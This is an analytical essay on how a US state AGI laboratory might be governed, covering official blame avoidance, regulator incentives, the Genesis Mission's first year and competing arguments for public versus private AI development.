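A state laboratory that trained its own model would have the weights and the training data, an advantage over a customer. If it built on a model licensed from a company, it might have neither. Either way, it would need people who could find hidden flaws, and most of them work for the companies or could earn more there. The Commerce Department's small testing center can't hire many of them.

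### Close ties and their remedies

This shortage is the best argument for close ties with industry. Reiss (2014) argues that such ties can give an agency better information, improve compliance and prevent unintended harm, and that an adversarial relationship has serious drawbacks. Some of the research that Emery and Faccio review supports this view. Financial firms became less risky after they hired former regulators, partly because they managed risk more actively. An agency that kept every AI company at a distance might write bad tests.

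The government has tried several ways to use contractors' skills without giving them influence. The Pentagon, for example, now buys from many AI companies, so it can switch if one fails. But a supplier that a rival can replace has less reason to insist on a safety condition, as in the Anthropic dispute, so competition protects safety only if the buyer asks for it.

In-house testers are a more direct remedy. They can compare a supplier's risk forecast with their own results, and they don't lose a fee if a model fails. They would still need to report to someone with no stake in the release.

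Permanent bans and waiting periods are meant to limit what former officials can do for a new employer. Former officials may never try to influence their old agency about a project they worked on. A 2017 law also bars former generals, admirals and civilians of similar rank from lobbying the Defense Department on defense matters for up to two years, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Defense Industry's Revolving Door* (2022). Emery and Faccio's results suggest that two years is about the right length, since firms gained nothing from hiring people who had been gone longer. But the law restricts only lobbying, so former officials can still take the job and advise colleagues who lobby. The Pentagon has asked Congress to drop the law's one-year restriction for one-star and two-star officers, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pentagon Wants To Make Military-Industrial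 Complex's Revolving Door Spin Even Faster*.

A stricter rule could bar an AGI project's safety testers from working for any of its suppliers for two years after they leave. Many good researchers would refuse the job, because two years away from frontier models would leave their skills badly out of date. The government could pay the testers during those two years, as financial firms often do for departing traders they bar from joining competitors, and let them do safety research at a university.

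## Blame avoidance: studies of how officials decide

Good testers can tell an official that a model is dangerous, but the official decides whether to release it. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains.

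American governors lose a noticeable share of the vote when unemployment rises but gain little when it falls. *News, Politics, and Negativity* reports an experiment in which viewers had stronger and longer physical reactions to negative news than to positive news. Voters would probably remember a laboratory director for one dangerous model and forget ten safe ones. That should make the director careful, at least about failures voters can see.

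### How an official might weigh a release

Suppose that a model has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident if an official approves it today, and that more testing would remove the danger. An accident would bring the official 100 units of blame, so the expected blame for approval is 0.02 × 100 = 2. If superiors would assign only 1 unit of blame for a delay, the official waits. If a rival country then succeeds with a similar model and the blame for delay rises to 5, the official approves, even though the risk of an accident is still 2 percent.

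This calculation of blame leaves out the harm to the public. A bigger accident would normally bring more blame, but only up to a point, because an official can lose a job and a reputation only once, and the worst accidents might leave nobody to assign blame.

A rival's release could also make an accident easier to excuse, since the official could say that everyone was taking the same risk. Weaver lists "jumping on the bandwagon" among the ways politicians avoid blame. If the excuse cut the blame for an accident from 100 to 40, the expected blame for approval would fall to 0.8, and the official would approve even if the expected blame for delay were only 1.

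### Regulators who keep companies quiet

Officials also worry about what colleagues and future employers think of them. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, modeled a regulator who wants to make the right decision but also wants a reputation for good judgment. She should be tough and review an electric utility's prices if its costs have fallen, but be generous and leave the prices alone if costs have risen. She has only an imperfect signal of the costs, while the utility knows them and publicizes her mistakes ("squawks") only when she has been tough.

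Suppose that half of all regulators are able and read the signal correctly 90 percent of the time, while the other half are weak and manage 60 percent. If they all follow the signal, outsiders will draw these conclusions:

| Decision | What outsiders learn | Chance they give that the regulator is able |
|---|---|---|
| Tough | It was right | 60 percent |
| Tough | It was wrong | 20 percent |
| Generous | Nothing | 50 percent |

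An able regulator can expect a reputation of 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56 percent after a tough decision, compared with 50 percent after a generous one. A weak regulator can expect only 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 percent after a tough decision, so a generous one protects her reputation. If she values her reputation more than about 3.3 times as much as being right, she will sometimes ignore a signal that a review is needed.

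In an AGI project, the tough decision would be to hold a model back, and the generous one would be to approve it. The agency or contractor waiting for the model would complain loudly if it was held back over a false alarm, so a tester who doubted her own judgment might prefer to approve. In Leaver's model, this bias disappears if outsiders also learn whether generous decisions were right. An accident might expose a bad AI release, but secrecy or slow-moving harm could hide the mistake for years.

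Leaver tested the theory on 99 electric utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Utility commissioners with short terms must think about their next job sooner, so they should be more eager to avoid complaints. The theory of capture predicts the opposite, because long terms give companies more time to corrupt a regulator. Leaver found that moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the yearly chance of a price review by about 12 percentage points where costs had fallen most, and had no effect where costs had risen most.

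Five states changed their terms during the period, mostly by shortening them. The share of their utilities facing a new review fell from 64 to 5 percent, while in states that kept long terms it fell from 57 to 25 percent. That difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the records don't consistently show whether the commission or the utility asked for the review. Leaver's estimate that an extra year in a term saved each household about $20 a year looks too high. It assumes that a household used about 31,000 kilowatt-hours, more than three times the usual amount, so $6 is probably closer.

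Leaver recommends longer terms and is skeptical of restrictions on later employment. A government could give AGI testers a long fixed term followed by a paid waiting period, so that they would have less reason to please their critics or a future employer.

### Defensive decisions in public offices

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration about their ten most important decisions of the past year. They called a decision defensive if the manager, to protect himself or herself, had knowingly passed over the best option for the organization. On average, 2.5 of the ten were defensive. Eighty percent of the managers admitted to at least one, and 17 percent said at least half their decisions were defensive.

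Elected politicians directly influenced the work of 327 managers, who did not report significantly more defensive decisions than the rest. In the examples managers gave, the most common motives were avoiding conflict (35 percent) and giving in to superiors (19 percent). Managers reported fewer defensive decisions in teams that discussed errors openly instead of looking for someone to blame, although the correlation was modest (−0.31). The survey relied on managers' own accounts, and those with the most to hide may not have answered.

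An experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave workplace scenarios to 315 managers. UC Riverside's *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (2025) describes them as employees of a large German public administration. The managers made defensive choices more often when the scenario had both a team whose members felt unsafe speaking up and a leader who lacked openness. A more open leader offset the effect of the unsafe team. An AGI laboratory might therefore get franker safety advice by choosing open managers, even if it couldn't shield them from politics.

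Defensive decisions aren't always cautious. Artinger and Gigerenzer's survey paper gives the example of investors before the 2008 financial crisis who bought assets they thought overpriced because everyone else was buying. Battini and Decarolis's *Defensive Administration* describes Italian officials who do nothing for fear of personal losses. Doing nothing is fairly safe while a model is still in the laboratory, but once thousands of people depend on the model, it means leaving the model running after a warning.

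### Approving a bad drug or delaying a good one

In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one. Newspapers can name the victims of a bad drug but not the patients who die waiting for a good one, who lie in an "invisible graveyard".

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated how strict the FDA should be if it weighed the illness and death caused by approving drugs that don't work against the illness and death caused by rejecting drugs that do. Under the usual standard, a drug that doesn't work has a 2.5 percent chance of passing its trial. They found that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer would be 27.9 percent, because patients with a terminal illness and no existing therapy lose so much if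 the FDA rejects a drug that works. But the usual standard was too lenient for less deadly conditions such as prostate cancer.

This only partly fits Tabarrok's argument, since fear of approving a bad drug should make the FDA too strict for every disease. The single threshold may reflect another kind of self-protection, because officials are hard to blame for using the customary number.

The FDA has also approved drugs it should have stopped. Public Citizen, a consumer group, cites the painkiller Duract, whose FDA reviewer had unsuccessfully sought a prominent warning about liver damage. Duract left the market after at least four deaths and eight liver transplants. Fortune (2022) reported that congressional investigators found the approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm "rife with irregularities" and criticized how closely the FDA had worked with the drug's maker. Delay can also draw criticism.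 In a July statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), a member attacked the FDA for demanding a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease.

Officials who delay an AGI model would probably be blamed more than drug regulators who delay a drug. Few patients know which unapproved drug would have saved them, but a president waiting for an AGI model would know who was holding it up.

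### The two-month rule for Covid-19 vaccines

In the summer of 2020, the FDA decided that companies would have to follow trial participants for a median of two months after their last dose before it would authorize a Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use. Krause and Gruber, who worked in the FDA's vaccine office, explained in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020) that side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks. The FDA usually wants at least six months of safety data for full approval, so two months was already a compromise. But the wait did harm, because thousands of Americans were dying of Covid-19 every week.

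By September it was clear that no vaccine could meet the condition before the presidential election on November 3. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-controlled House panel, later found that the White House had blocked the formal guidance for weeks. President Trump publicly called the guidance "a political move". On October 6, the FDA published the two-month condition in briefing papers for its outside advisers without asking for White House approval. Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, cleared the guidance later that day. Administration officials told reporters they had been reviewing the guidance and had not blocked it, according to GBH (2020).

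The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, told the panel that he had opposed changes to the guidance partly because press coverage of them would reduce public trust in the vaccines. Here the prospect of criticism helped protect a safety standard. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) is labeled "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations", but once the number was public, anyone who lowered it would have had to explain why.

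Pressure for speed grew when Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine in early December, much as a rival's success raises the blame for delay in the example above. On December 11, Trump publicly demanded that Hahn release the vaccines. Press reports said Meadows had told Hahn to resign if the FDA did not authorize Pfizer's vaccine that day. Hahn himself recalled an unfinished remark that might have been about his job. The FDA authorized the vaccine that day, but it had decided to do so the evening before, after its advisers met, so the threat probably changed the timing very little.

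### Avoiding blame at the expense of safety

*The Blame Game* (Hood, 2011) groups the ways of avoiding blame into three strategies: shaping how people see a problem, changing who is responsible for it, and choosing policies or procedures that are hard to criticize. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) add that officials try to avoid blame both before and after something goes wrong. Each of Hood's strategies could make an AGI laboratory more dangerous.

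An official can limit what people learn about an incident by hiding it or classifying the report on it. In October 2022, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reported that Trump administration officials had tried to block scientific reports by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and to destroy evidence of their interference.

Officials can shift responsibility to a contractor or a committee. The German researchers describe managers who hire consultants after making a decision, so that the consultants can take the blame if it fails. A director might similarly ask a contractor to certify a model, knowing that the contractor wants it released. A committee can improve a decision if its members know more than the director, but each member may feel less responsible for the result.

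Following procedure also protects officials from blame, as it does in Wilson's procedural agencies. A tester who has completed the checklist can defend themselves to investigators, even if the checklist omitted the model's most dangerous behavior.

### What companies have to fear

Companies face lawsuits as well as criticism, and compensation can grow with the number of victims. Suppose a company worth 10,000 units faces the same 2 percent risk of an accident, and courts would make it pay for all the harm, up to its full worth. Its expected cost is 20 units if the accident would do 1,000 units of harm and 100 if it would do 5,000. An official who expects 100 units of blame for either accident has an expected blame of 2 units in both cases. But the company's expected cost stops rising at 200 units, because an accident that did 10,000 units of harm would already take everything it has.

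Fear of lawsuits can strongly affect doctors' decisions. Artinger and Gigerenzer's paper cites a 2005 study in which 93 percent of US doctors reported practicing defensively, such as by ordering unnecessary scans. The German managers, by contrast, rarely mentioned legal consequences. Unnecessary tests waste a lot of money in medicine, but an AI laboratory might reasonably accept that expense.

Reputation and share price give companies further reasons to avoid a visible accident, but they also reward success more generously than politics does. An executive with shares can become very rich from a popular model, while an official may get little more than good publicity. When nobody is pressing for a release, the official has less reason than the executive to take risks. A company has more reason to be careful if its victims could prove what caused the harm.

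### Making caution easier to defend

A government could change what officials have to fear without finding more virtuous officials. The table applies some possible changes to the earlier example, with invented effects:

| Situation | Expected blame for approval | Blame for delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival has succeeded | 2 | 1 | Wait |
| The same, but secrecy leaves a 40 percent chance that voters hear of an accident | 0.8 | 1 | Approve |
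| The same, but a committee takes 70 percent of the blame | 0.6 | 1 | Approve |
| A rival has succeeded | 2 | 5 | Approve |
| The same, but the official must sign a public record of a failed test, which triples the blame for an accident | 6 | 5 | Wait |
| The same, but a published standard requires the delay and cuts the blame for it to 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Wait |

Hood points out that blame can be useful because it helps establish who is responsible. A law could require one named official to sign each release, and anyone who overruled that official to sign as well. Otherwise the White House could demand a release and leave the laboratory's director to answer for it. Officials may also overestimate how much accepting responsibility would hurt them. Poliscidata's *Taking the Fall Beats Shifting Blame* summarizes an experiment in which voters preferred leaders who accepted responsibility for a crisis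 to those who blamed someone else.

Heavier blame also gives people more reason to hide problems, so the law would need to protect staff who report incidents. For example, a tester could keep her job if she promptly reported her own mistake but lose it if she concealed it. Artinger and Gigerenzer recommend judging managers by how they made a decision rather than how it turned out, because a good process can still lead to a bad result. In an AI laboratory, that judgment should cover how managers dealt with objections as well as whether they completed the checklist.

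Publishing test results would work best if it covered both the models officials approved and those they held back. Otherwise outsiders would see the false alarms but not the careless approvals, and testers would have the same reason to be lenient as Leaver's weaker regulators. If the results were too sensitive to publish, an outside board with security clearances could review both kinds of decision, provided the laboratory could not deny it access.

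## The Genesis Mission: one year of observation

The Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department has run since November 2025, is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. President Trump created it with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Its first year allows a rough check of the models' predictions about budgets, scope, districts and allies.

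### What the program builds

The department is building what the order calls the American Science and Security Platform. It links the national laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing, government scientific data and partly automated laboratories. Researchers are meant to use it to train models for particular fields of science and to run AI agents that test hypotheses. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, directs the program, while the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) lists all 17 of its national laboratories as participants, and contractors operate all but one of them.

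Genesis applies AI to science and is not a frontier AGI laboratory. The projects in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) include a simulation of a fusion machine, a fivefold expansion of a database of RNA structures, and chip designs for use in space. "Super intelligence" in that title is the government's new name for AI and doesn't signal a new goal. Private companies supply some of the advanced models that researchers use.

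A later president could try to use the platform to pursue AGI, since the order calls for computers capable of large-scale model training. But *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the think tank Institute for Progress, points out that industry spends far more on computing than the federal government can.

### The request for more money

The executive order committed no money, so the department began with funds it already had. By mid-2026 it had awarded $320 million to develop the platform and offered another $294 million for research teams. Most of this came from its regular budget, according to IFP. A 2025 law added $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

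In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said that Genesis needed larger appropriations and a bipartisan law to survive political change. The law is a sensible goal, since agencies founded by statute tended to last longer in Lewis's data. In November he told Wilkinson, in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026), that the program was "limited by funding" and said, "I have no bigger priority in my life than Congress".

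The White House had asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support Genesis and build AI supercomputers. Both chambers rejected the request, Wilkinson reports. Figures from the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) show what the House bill would do instead:

| Billions of dollars | 2026 budget | President's 2027 request | House bill for 2027 |
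|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | 8.25 | 7.14 | 8.53 |
| Office of AI and Quantum | none | 1.20 | none |
| Total | 8.25 | 8.34 | 8.53 |

The request would have raised the total by only about 1 percent. It would mainly have moved money from the department's established research office to a new one. The House bill provides more money than the president requested but keeps it in the established office. The House Appropriations Committee says the bill increases support for AI work, including Genesis.

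The House rewrote the offer, so it acted more like the committee in Miller and Moe's model than the sponsor in Niskanen's. But it did lack information, as Niskanen assumed sponsors do. According to the American Geophysical Union (AGU 2026), the House committee asked for more detail on the program's costs and infrastructure needs.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its draft bill on November 12. Wilkinson reports that it recommends a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three Energy Department offices. That is 39 percent of the new office's $1.2 billion, but the larger figure also included quantum research. Congress has not passed a final bill, and the department is running on temporary funding at 2026 levels, which is due to expire on December 11, 2026.

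So the director sought more money, as the budget model predicts, but hasn't got what the White House requested. His asking is weak evidence for the model anyway. The director of a useful program that was short of money would say the same things, and Genesis drew more than 5,000 proposals, which Gil called a department record. (Researchers will apply for almost any large new fund, so the number doesn't prove that the program is worth more money either.)

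### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

According to Cho, scientists feared from the start that the department would carve its new offices out of the Office of Science, which funds much of American physics. The 2027 budget request proposed doing so. It would also have cut biological and environmental research by 54 percent from its 2026 level. According to AIP, the department's work on modeling the Earth and its environment would have shrunk by 76 percent, and what remained would have focused on "harnessing AI" and working with Genesis.

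By November 2026, there were also reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to the program. Gil disputed them in an interview with Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

The two sides may mean different things by "diverting". IFP found that the department drew the program's research topics largely from existing projects at the national laboratories. Putting the Genesis name on a fusion project that a laboratory already runs makes the program look bigger without taking money from any scientist. But if the department drops a biology competition to pay for Genesis awards, biologists lose funding. Outsiders would need project-level accounts to tell how much of each has happened. Moving money toward a new priority can also be good management. The Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group, wants firmer limits on redirecting research funds, and Congress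 hasn't settled those either.

### New goals and old ones

The program's goals grew less over the year than Wilkinson suggests. Wilkinson writes that they expanded to include doubling the productivity of American research and several aims in quantum computing. But the department had already promised to double productivity in its press release about the launch, which McKenzie (2025) quotes in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, and the executive order had already listed quantum information science among its priority fields.

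Most of the later additions are more specific promises. In Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (March 2026), Gil named quantum computers that aren't prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. In September the department opened a competition to build the quantum computer. Although a late quantum computer wouldn't endanger anyone, a deadline like 2028 could create the kind of pressure NASA's managers felt over Node 2.

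The order asked for at least 20 research challenges, and the department chose 26. They range from fusion to designing buildings and digitizing old nuclear records. IFP advised the department to choose fewer, saying that "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26".

IFP classes six of the 26 challenges as national security. Five concern nuclear weapons or materials, including one that aims to shorten the time between designing a new weapon and producing it. The sixth concerns supplies of critical minerals. The NNSA also got 43 percent of the money in the 2025 law. Neither figure measures the military share of all Genesis spending. That share isn't a sign of mission creep, because national security was one of the program's three stated aims at launch.

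The evidence for the prediction that the program would spread to new purposes is therefore weak. Genesis was very broad from the beginning, the order requires the department to revise its list of challenges every year, and a general research tool has many legitimate uses. A use that nobody mentioned at the launch, such as domestic law enforcement, would be stronger evidence, but none of the 26 challenges fits that description.

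### Awards and the 50 states

In July the department chose 278 projects, involving 342 institutions. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. Sixteen of the 17 national laboratories take part in at least one. By October the first-year cohort had grown to 297 projects, and the department had announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million. It announced $96 million for early-career researchers at the same time, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026).

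The subheading of the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) refers to a "historic RFA response spanning all 50 states". An RFA is a request for applications, so the phrase means that applications came from every state. The announcement doesn't say how many states had winning applicants, though a hurried reader could easily think they all did.

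This emphasis fits the shared-cost model. IFP expects the same politics to make the program hard to narrow, because senators and representatives may oppose funding that brings nothing to their state or district. But the department accepted only about one proposal in 18, so it was not giving something to every applicant. Universities and laboratories are also spread across the country, so an honest review would scatter the awards too. Testing for favoritism would require comparing each state's success rate with its seats on the committees that fund the department, or with its vote for the president.

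Genesis has so far avoided the worst of the trade-off between surviving politically and being able to stop. The largest of the July projects is a three-year, $60 million effort on nuclear energy, and officials could end any one of them without closing the rest. New supercomputers would be harder to give up once a laboratory had built its plans around them.

### Partners and what they get

About 15 federal agencies have joined and committed more than $5 billion. NASA (2026) announced its support in July. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) explains that the commitments include awards, datasets and the use of facilities, so the total is not a cash budget. Companies have committed another $2.5 billion in computing power, model access and similar help. The program's consortium of companies, universities and other organizations grew from about 40 members in July to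 about 70 in November. Japan agreed to a $1 billion partnership to share information.

Niskanen expected suppliers to help an agency raise demand for its work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are among the organizations that have signed agreements with the department, and all three could gain if scientists come to depend on their products. IFP says members get access to the department's data, expertise and facilities in return for their contributions. A gift of model access may also cost a company much less than its listed value.

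The alliance did form, but with a president's help. The executive order directed Kratsios to bring in other agencies and the energy secretary to find outside partners, so members may have joined more out of obedience than self-interest. Scientists at NASA may simply find the tools useful. Nothing in the public record suggests that a partner has demanded a dangerous change to the program, as the Air Force arguably did with the shuttle, although agencies can propose their own challenges.

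These allies haven't yet persuaded Congress to grant the $1.2 billion, but their stated commitments total more than six times that amount. A state AGI laboratory with similar backing might be able to keep working for a while after legislators cut its budget. Congress could prevent this by limiting what the laboratory may accept from companies and other agencies.

### What the program publishes about AI safety

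The department publishes little about the safety of the AI in Genesis. The executive order's security rules cover classified information, supply chains, cybersecurity and the vetting of users. They protect the platform from spies and thieves, but don't require anyone to test whether a model behaves dangerously.

The order also requires a yearly report on six subjects, including the platform's capabilities, research results, partnerships and any further authority the program needs. The list does not include AI safety, test results or incidents. The report goes to the president, not to Congress or the public, and the first was due by November 24, 2026.

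The Department of Energy's web page for the program, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), has main sections on the challenges, the platform and the partners, but none on AI safety. The House Science Committee's summary of the budget request gives a single figure for the proposed AI office, so it doesn't show whether any of that money would go to safety. Without a separate budget line for safety, outsiders can't check the predictions about safety spending.

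The department may do more than it publishes. Its nuclear specialists already help test Claude, and some tests of Genesis models might be classified. Most of the projects are also far less dangerous than an AGI would be, so a lighter approach may be reasonable for a model that designs enzymes or maps underground heat.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) saw the order as a chance to modernize oversight of research that could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, such as some biotechnology research. One of the 26 challenges would use AI to automate safety analyses at hazardous nuclear sites and halve the time spent on planning and documents. An error in those analyses could weaken protections that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has been struggling to inspect.

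### How much one program can tell us

Genesis is a year old, and Congress is still considering its first full budget. As far as the public knows, Gil has not had to delay a dangerous model, report a serious AI incident or refuse a harmful use. The program therefore offers evidence about how officials seek money and support, but almost none about the decisions that would make an AGI laboratory safe.

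The Genesis Mission has no private counterpart to compare it with. A startup with a promising product would also look for money, announce ambitious dates and recruit partners. Many of the figures come from the Department of Energy or the mission's director, who both want the program to look popular.

We also tend to notice the programs that get started. The Biden administration proposed a similar effort, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology, which never got beyond planning. This suggests that officials cannot build a coalition for every AI program they like.

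More telling evidence may come when some of the 297 projects fail. The cost-sharing and pork-barrel theories predict that the department will struggle to end them, especially where a legislator's district would lose money. A well-run research program would end failed projects and publish what went wrong.

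## The arguments of AI governance writers

The Genesis Mission has not yet had to handle a dangerous model, so writers who take sides on state control argue mostly from judgment and analogy. They disagree about how officials and companies behave, and about whether to worry most about accidents, theft or abuse of power.

### The case for state control

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes one argument about theft and another about command. He thinks no company alone could protect its models from a determined Chinese intelligence service. Protection would take strict vetting, constant monitoring and guarded data centers, some of which only a government can provide. He considers this argument almost decisive, because an American lab's caution achieves little if a careless foreign lab has copied its model.

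Aschenbrenner compares command of superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to command of nuclear weapons. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in charge of the nuclear arsenal. He argues that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government without the help of employees, because AI would already do most of their work. Aschenbrenner would rather rely on the courts and constitutional limits that have restrained governments for hundreds of years.

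But if AI can replace the employees who might refuse a chief executive's orders, a president could also use it to replace the generals whose refusal Aschenbrenner counts on. He partly addresses this by proposing outside checks, such as Senate confirmation of key officials and a partnership with allied democracies.

He is less sure that a government project would be competent. He concedes that governments have "poor incentives", and his history of the atomic bomb includes discouraging examples. Officials made the physicist Enrico Fermi wait months for an initial grant of only $6,000, and later ignored a British report on the bomb for months. On safety, he argues that companies would do worse because competition pushes them to race, and that regulation would be too slow for a crisis that changed every week.

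Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, objects mainly to the companies' owners, whom he considers untrustworthy and whose power he calls "a sovereignty question". He argues that outsiders can't see enough of the laboratories to know whether they are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. He also attacks a bill that Anthropic has promoted in Congress. As he reads it, regulators could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

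Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies and would pay their owners nothing. The Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, so the courts would probably reject the refusal to pay. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a president might still use the act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, although lawyers dispute this, especially without approval from Congress.

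The Defense Production Act also poses a political problem. Ackerman fears that the AI industry is becoming part of the "Security State", but the act would put the companies under the president and quite possibly the Pentagon. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) makes a related objection from the left, that public ownership doesn't guarantee democratic control and that elites could keep running the technology.

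The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders blame incentives more than owners. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they point out that the founders of both companies set out to be more responsible than their rivals, and that the market then co-opted them. If so, more honest owners would not help for long. Part ownership by the state might not help either. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), they argue that companies that give up stock expect to gain more from favorable policies, because the government would want to protect its investment.

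*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) makes a milder proposal. The government would build its own data centers and models alongside private ones, and regulate AI companies like public utilities. For example, it could stop a cloud provider from also developing models, so that the provider had no reason to favor its own models. Sitaraman and Pascal expect companies to neglect public goods that bring in no money. They also worry about dependence on a few suppliers, and cite Musk's power over Ukraine's use of his Starlink satellite network.

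Sitaraman and Pascal expect a public laboratory to face more oversight from Congress, the courts and the press. But in a passage that Lockwood quotes in *A critique of the call for public AI*, they say that the government would probably first encounter a superintelligence in a closed, classified facility, and they count this as an advantage over a company. The press and most of Congress couldn't oversee such a laboratory because they couldn't enter it. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight.

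### Hiring and keeping the staff

Glenn Lockwood, who works on AI infrastructure and used to work on government supercomputing, thinks proposals like Sitaraman and Pascal's fail on staffing. They hope that public service will attract "a more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood replies that no such people exist in AI. He thinks the best researchers would have to earn more than the president, and that money alone would not keep them in a slow organization that works by consensus and rarely removes poor performers. He adds that a budget dispute in Congress could leave a data center full of expensive chips idle for days or weeks.

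Sitaraman and Pascal accept that the government would have to change to hire so many experts, and call this "a feature, not a bug". Some evidence supports them. Ball (2025) is skeptical of government but notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired able experts. But the American institute has since lost several directors, and a testing institute needs far fewer people than a laboratory that builds frontier models.

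Lockwood's objection is strongest against a new laboratory staffed by civil servants. A nationalized company would already have its researchers, though it might struggle to keep them. A contractor-operated laboratory could pay above the government scale. Lockwood himself worked for a contractor, which kept paying him when Congress failed to pass a budget.

### The case for private development

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer makes the general case for markets and opposes both outright nationalization and government stakes in companies. He argues that competing firms discover which ideas work by trying them, while a government owner would have to decide in advance which firms, technical methods and uses to support. He would deal with the risks through broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

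This process depends on learning from failure. It works well for chatbots, because a bad one loses customers to a better one, but nobody could learn much from a failure that killed most people. Customers also can't reward a company for safety they can't observe. Thierer's argument is therefore more convincing about usefulness and price than about catastrophic risk. To address that risk, he would still need regulators who could keep up with the technology.

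David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, worries more about abuse. In response to Bernie Sanders's plan for a 50 percent public stake, he warned of "corporate-government fusion" and a central government AI that could rewrite history, watch Americans and make benefits depend on approved behavior (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He expects officials to turn such a system against conservatives.

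Anyone who expects to lose an election someday has reason to take this seriously, whatever their politics. But Sacks says the fusion is already under way, so private ownership evidently hasn't prevented it. Agencies can buy surveillance tools from companies, and a company could shape what millions of people see. Senator Sanders, by contrast, sees the same stake as a way to protect the public.

Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* describes a later study by Sitaraman and Karun Parek that distinguishes two kinds of public involvement, "state-corporate fusion" and public options. Sitaraman and Pascal proposed a public option. Sacks's warning applies most directly to fusion, although a government could also abuse a model it owned.

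Ball uses public choice theory to argue against a central regulator, not a central developer. He expects AI companies to influence such a regulator, partly because it would depend on their expertise. He also expects teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies to lobby it to restrict products that compete with them. He thinks Congress might underfund the regulator, as it has the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on AI chips, even though both parties have supported those controls.

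Not all of this applies to a state laboratory:

- Professions could press the laboratory not to build tools that compete with them. This would slow some uses of AI without making dangerous models safer.
- Congress might not starve the laboratory, because large programs with contractors in many districts often keep their money for too long. It could still underfund the safety office inside it.
- Ball argues that companies won't trust a government regulator with commercial secrets. A merger would remove much of that problem.
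- He objects to giving government a monopoly on regulation, because nobody could compare its work with a competitor's. A single state laboratory would raise the same difficulty.

Ball instead proposes that the government license competing private bodies to certify AI companies. Companies that join would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Companies could choose the most lenient certifier, though Ball includes safeguards against this. His plan would also weaken the fear of lawsuits, one of the few pressures for safety that a company feels more than an agency does.

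### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, compares a single project with several. It concludes that the overall effect of centralizing is very unclear but "probably net bad". A single project could be private, so this comparison differs somewhat from one between state and private control.

A single project would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much, since teams inside it could still compete and regulation could slow the companies even if they stayed separate. Separate companies also have reasons to be careful, because they can examine each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible. If a single project widened the American lead over China, it would leave more time for caution. But centralizing might also prompt China to speed up, and pausing would be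 politically harder for a project created to beat China.

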